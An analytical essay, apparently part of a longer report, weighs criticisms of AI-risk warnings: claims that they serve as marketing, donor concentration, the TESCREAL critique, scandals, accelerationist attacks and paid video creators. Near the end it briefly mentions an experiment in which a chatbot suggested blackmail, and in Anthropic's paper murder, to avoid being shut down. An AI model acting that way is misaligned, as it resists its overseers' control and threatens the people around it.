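Critics argue that warnings about AI risk work as advertising and that listeners should discount them. An AI company makes money if investors and customers think its product is extremely powerful, and few claims make a product sound more powerful than the claim that it could kill everyone. Richard Seymour makes this case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on a technology's hype and adds to it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to go public at enormous valuations, so they needed to give investors a reason to believe that AI was worth the money.

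Neither writer accuses the insiders of lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say, and Serazio thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it. This makes the argument harder to answer. Coxon left before his shares vested, which is good evidence that he is sincere, but sincere warnings can still raise a company's share price.

Other commentators doubt that the warnings work as marketing. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion, imagines a door-to-door salesman who mentions that his microwaves might wipe out humanity, and says he would show the man out and call the FBI. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians responded to the warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, which could hurt both companies just as they prepared to sell shares. It calls the warnings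 "a massive failure" if they were meant as marketing. It also notes that whistleblowers can gain from podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups even when companies lose. None of these writers measured the warnings' effect on sales or investment.

The fear of AI predates the companies accused of inventing it. David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the concern was decades old and that he had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In late 2023, when OpenAI had far more to sell, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon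 and Nvidia also profited from AI in those years but mostly played down the danger.

The timing looks more suspicious in 2026, when insiders' warnings grew louder as the share sales approached. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely took Hubinger's support for Coxon as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. Meta's leaders didn't sign the 2023 extinction statement, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since written that humanity might lose control of a superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Recent progress may have persuaded him, or he may have found the language useful.

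AI companies can hardly dispel suspicion about their risk warnings through public statements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that if they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions on AI, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing. If they stopped warning, critics could accuse them of a cover-up. Someone who takes both warnings and silence as proof of bad faith would need evidence other than what executives say. Internal emails might show marketing staff planning the warnings. An experiment could compare what business customers would pay after reading a product description with an extinction warning and what others would pay after reading the same description without it. Nobody appears to have published such emails or such an experiment.

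David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, makes a different charge, that Anthropic wants to shape regulation for its own benefit. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an admiring account on a partisan site, quotes him accusing the company in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposed body that would test models before release, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* makes nearly the opposite accusation, that industry leaders talk up catastrophe so that governments will defer to their expertise and let them regulate themselves.

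The two theories predict different lobbying. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties mainly on developers of models costing over $100 million to train. The Indian Express theory would predict this opposition. Anthropic gave an amended version cautious support, which fits Sacks's theory better, but the bill would have spared most start-ups because their models cost less to train. Anyone worried about regulatory capture can check whom each proposed law would burden, and the danger from AI could be real even if a particular law serves its backers' interests.

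One objection to Coxon is about what he disclosed, not about anybody's motives. According to Fortune (2026), the journalists Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg complained that he gave no specific examples of negligence and revealed nothing secret. He had told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so he probably had few examples to give. His post is therefore better evidence of what people at the companies believe than of what the companies have done wrong.

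### A small set of donors

Sacks also blames the public's dislike of AI on what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded campaign that in his view includes former Biden officials. The more careful version is that a few donors who already feared AI paid for much of the research, training, surveys and journalism on the subject. If so, warnings from a researcher, a pollster and a reporter may not be independent of one another.

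The best-known dispute is over the 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, which has received money from Coefficient Giving and Effective Altruism Funds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the complaints. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (about 14%) took part. Half of those who answered put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5% or more.

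Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, objected that AI Impacts hadn't recruited from the main conferences on AI ethics.

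Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that the field should have at least one survey on whether its researchers fear extinction. She had also written about the arguments against that fear, and said that her colleagues' opinions varied more than people thought. Her team had already surveyed researchers from more conferences in response to criticism of its earlier surveys. She admitted that she could do little about the complaint that the group belonged to effective altruism, short of denouncing the movement.

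The survey's answers support Dietterich better than its funding does. Different respondents received different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% when the question covered any way AI might cause the disaster, and 10% when it covered only a failure to control AI systems. An event can't be less likely than one of the ways it could happen, so many respondents were probably guessing. Advocates can choose the figure they prefer. Aaron Scher of MIRI gave the median as about 10% in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), without mentioning the 5%.

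Some donors also have a financial interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that two major donors to AI safety were early investors in Anthropic: Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy is Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Opponents say the rules that safety groups want would favour Anthropic. Anthropic responds that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

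Personal ties add to the appearance of a conflict. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. He worries that many of them are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them, which would mean that the money and friendships make their warnings too gentle.

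The donors are few because government funding is lacking, but their money may still have affected the results. Medical researchers have studied the same problem by comparing drug trials funded by manufacturers with trials funded by others, and found that the manufacturers' trials reached favourable conclusions more often. A similar comparison for AI would need several teams with different funders to ask the same kinds of researchers the same questions.

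### The ideas behind the warnings

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the field's intellectual ancestry. Their 2024 First Monday paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is named for the initials of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technology transforming humans or leading to far greater intelligence. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven overlap in people and ideas and have their roots in 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say racist and other discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability.

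Some of these connections are real. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, apologised in 2023 for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites the 2010 *Cosmist Manifesto* by Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term AGI.

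Critics say the acronym treats rival groups as one movement. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, argued that Torres had misunderstood the philosophies and taken thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a left-wing transhumanist think tank, called the idea a conspiracy theory. These critics sympathise with some of the movements they defend, so they also have a stake in the dispute.

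An idea's origins are also a poor guide to whether it is correct. The eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the correlation coefficient, which scientists of every political opinion still use. A better test is whether the argument still works without the objectionable beliefs. Bostrom's paperclip argument needs no premise about improving the human race. It doesn't depend on longtermism either, since a person who cares nothing about people born in a thousand years can still object to dying soon. Gebru and Torres's criticism has more force on the question of how much money and attention to take from today's problems to prevent extinction, because longtermism does affect the answer.

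In their paper, they argue that engineers can't properly test a system as loosely defined as AGI, and they urge researchers to build systems for specific tasks. They don't conclude that AGI would be safe, and on whether anybody should be building it now, they are closer to MIRI than to the companies.

### Scandals

Several scandals have led critics to say that the community can't be trusted. The cases differ widely in what courts or investigators have established and in how many people were involved.

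The collapse of FTX is the most firmly established. A jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He had gone into finance on the advice of effective altruists, to earn money to give away, and the company's charitable fund had promised about $160 million to projects including AI safety work. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that people had warned leaders of the movement about his conduct years earlier. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed much of the movement, hired a law firm to investigate and said the firm had found no evidence that its staff or trustees knew of the fraud. The charity had an interest in that result, and the finding does not rule out that they ignored signs of bad character.

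Critics can fairly question the judgement of people who claimed to think unusually well about unlikely disasters but missed the fraud at FTX, whose founder was one of their own donors. But Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that examines companies for a living, also missed it and lost over $200 million. Few Americans connect the fraud with effective altruism, though the connection may matter more to officials and journalists.

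In February 2023, seven women told Time that they had experienced sexual misconduct in the effective altruism community, ranging from harassment to assault. A Bloomberg article the next month contained similar accounts from the Bay Area's rationalist circles. A trustee of Effective Ventures acknowledged that he was one of the men Time had described, apologised and resigned from the board. Most of the other accounts are allegations that no public inquiry or trial has examined.

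Some of the women said it was hard to complain because work, housing, romance and funding were mixed together. This criticism of how the community is organised would matter even if the number of cases were typical. To show that the community is worse than a university department or a technology company, researchers would have to ask people in all three the same questions. A woman deciding whether to join doesn't need to wait for that comparison. Application figures for the MATS fellowship can't show whether the reports put women off, because the records by gender begin in winter 2024–25.

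The Zizians are a much smaller group, which the press named after Ziz, a blogger who had moved in Bay Area rationalist circles. In early 2025, newspapers linked the group to six deaths since 2022, including those of a California landlord and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Two of the dead were associates of the group. Prosecutors charged several people, but charges don't prove guilt, and convicting one person wouldn't prove the others guilty.

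The group had turned against the community's organisations well before the killings. In 2019, police arrested Ziz and three others who were protesting outside a gathering of the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley non-profit that teaches reasoning. A handful of people who broke with a community of thousands are weak evidence about its typical member. It is still reasonable to ask whether the community looks after vulnerable newcomers well when it tells them that the world may soon end, but answering that would require studying many of them.

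### "Doomers" and accelerationists

Opponents of risk advocates also have a culture and rich backers. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) divides the debate into people who warn of existential risk, "accelerationists" who want AI developed as fast as possible, and scholars who focus on the harm AI does now. Accelerationists and their political allies call the first group "doomers". The label covers people with very different opinions, from MIRI's leaders, who want nobody to build superintelligence, to Dario Amodei, whose company is trying to build it.

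*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump went further in September 2026, calling the industry's warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and putting them in the same category as the Russia investigation. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Basu mentions no evidence of a plan. Even if friends had helped Coxon publicise his resignation, as campaigners of all kinds do, that wouldn't tell us whether he was right.

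A memo that circulated in the White House that month attacked effective altruism as a fringe, cultish group that valued "shrimp over families". According to Axios, its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work in the White House. The memo named Amodei as one of the people who had built the movement and mentioned Bankman-Fried. It also listed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without directly connecting them to Amodei. Amodei has repeatedly said he isn't a member of the movement. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term, though her husband once ran a philanthropy that funded AI safety.

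The same article contains one of the few recorded cases in which someone seems to have lost a chance to be heard because of their manner. When Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird", a senior official said. Amodei's politics and his disputes with the administration were also reasons to keep him away, so his oddness may have been the polite explanation. On 29 September, five days after the article appeared, he was at the White House with other AI executives.

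Accelerationists are open to the same kind of attack. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists existential risk and "tech ethics" as enemies and compares preventing life-saving AI to murder. It names Filippo Marinetti, who co-wrote the founding manifesto of Italian Fascism, as one of its "patron saints." Someone could dismiss accelerationism on that basis, much as others dismiss AI safety because of eugenics, but Marinetti's beliefs have no bearing on whether AI will cure diseases.

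Their money raises the same questions as the safety donors' money. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that may spend unlimited sums on elections) with over $100 million in commitments. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have backed super PACs, and that Sacks has started one. An investor in AI companies gains directly from lighter rules, so his reassurances deserve at least as much suspicion as a safety charity's warnings.

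OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed "doomer" rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. A blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Violent language can be dangerous, so advocates have reason to be careful with it. But one alleged attacker is poor evidence of what the book's readers are like, just as the Zizians are poor evidence of what rationalists are like.

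### Who should decide

Some critics mainly object to the power that warnings give insiders. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complains that journalists assume the people who make AI must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW that the biggest danger was the capture and centralised control of AI, because AI will stand between people and most of their information.

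The objections look different once the truth of a warning is kept apart from the right to make policy.

| Objection | Effect on the warning's truth | Effect on who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings are marketing | Weakens the companies' word, but not that of people with nothing to sell | Strong reason not to let companies write the rules |
| A few donors pay for the research | Reason to want independent studies | Reason to disclose donors and limit their influence |
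| The ideas have bad ancestors | Almost none | Reason to ask whose values set the priorities |
| Members were involved in scandals | Little, beyond doubts about some leaders' judgement | Reason to check how leaders handle money and complaints |
| Opponents profit from faster AI | Weakens their reassurances | Strong reason not to let them block rules alone |

If AI did pose a real danger of extinction, the case for public control would be stronger, because everyone would bear the risk. Someone can therefore believe Hubinger's estimate and still want neither Anthropic nor its critics to decide what happens next.

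Misplaced alarm can also produce bad laws. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) reports that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which the paper calls a "wishful worry", until campaigners shifted attention to the actual harms of AI that supposedly reads people's emotions. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff's broader complaint that talk of an AI takeover diverts regulators from the power a few companies already hold. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of such distraction among readers, though they didn't study regulators.

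*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into steps and examines whether existential-risk talk causes the hype, investment and corporate influence that critics attribute to it. It finds that AI companies probably owe their prominence to the power and resources they already had, and that many risk advocates also care about present harms, which adds to the case for oversight now. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, has a more practical concern. She told the Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised policymakers into embracing or resisting AI safety, while civil rights needed more attention.

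### New messengers

Some risk advocates have responded by finding other people to speak for them. For about a decade, their donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, think tanks and governments to take existential risk seriously. According to the Inquirer, some groups now pay online video makers, many of whom already had large audiences for science or technology.

The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society. Seven were women, and most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and lived mostly in London, makes TikTok videos about AI and work. She said about 70% of her audience were women, many of whom might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media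 projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, has reached far more people through established YouTube creators than through its own channel, whose videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make received 1.6 million views, and an episode that it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, received 1.8 million. These figures mostly reflect audiences that the creators had already built. They don't show whether viewers believed the warning, remembered it or told their representatives.

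When new people took up the warnings, the message often changed too. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research non-profit, advised the fellows to drop jargon such as "mesa-optimizers" because nobody outside the field would understand it. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title will do little to persuade critics who already call the warnings sensational.

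An independent messenger may also disagree with the sponsor. Green takes the risk seriously enough to discuss it, but told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His viewers may trust him more because he isn't a campaigner, and then adopt his doubts. The Future of Life Institute boasts that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon support the same declaration, but the politicians and commentators who have joined the cause don't necessarily fear extinction either.

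Payment could also undo some of the benefit of a new messenger. Viewers who learn that a campaign group sponsored a video have a reason to discount it, just as readers did when they learned who funded AI Impacts. No published study appears to have measured either effect. A group such as ControlAI could sponsor a random half of a list of suitable channels and survey subscribers to all of them before the videos appear and a month after. It could also show separate groups the same video with and without a notice naming the sponsor, to measure how much knowing about the payment reduces trust.
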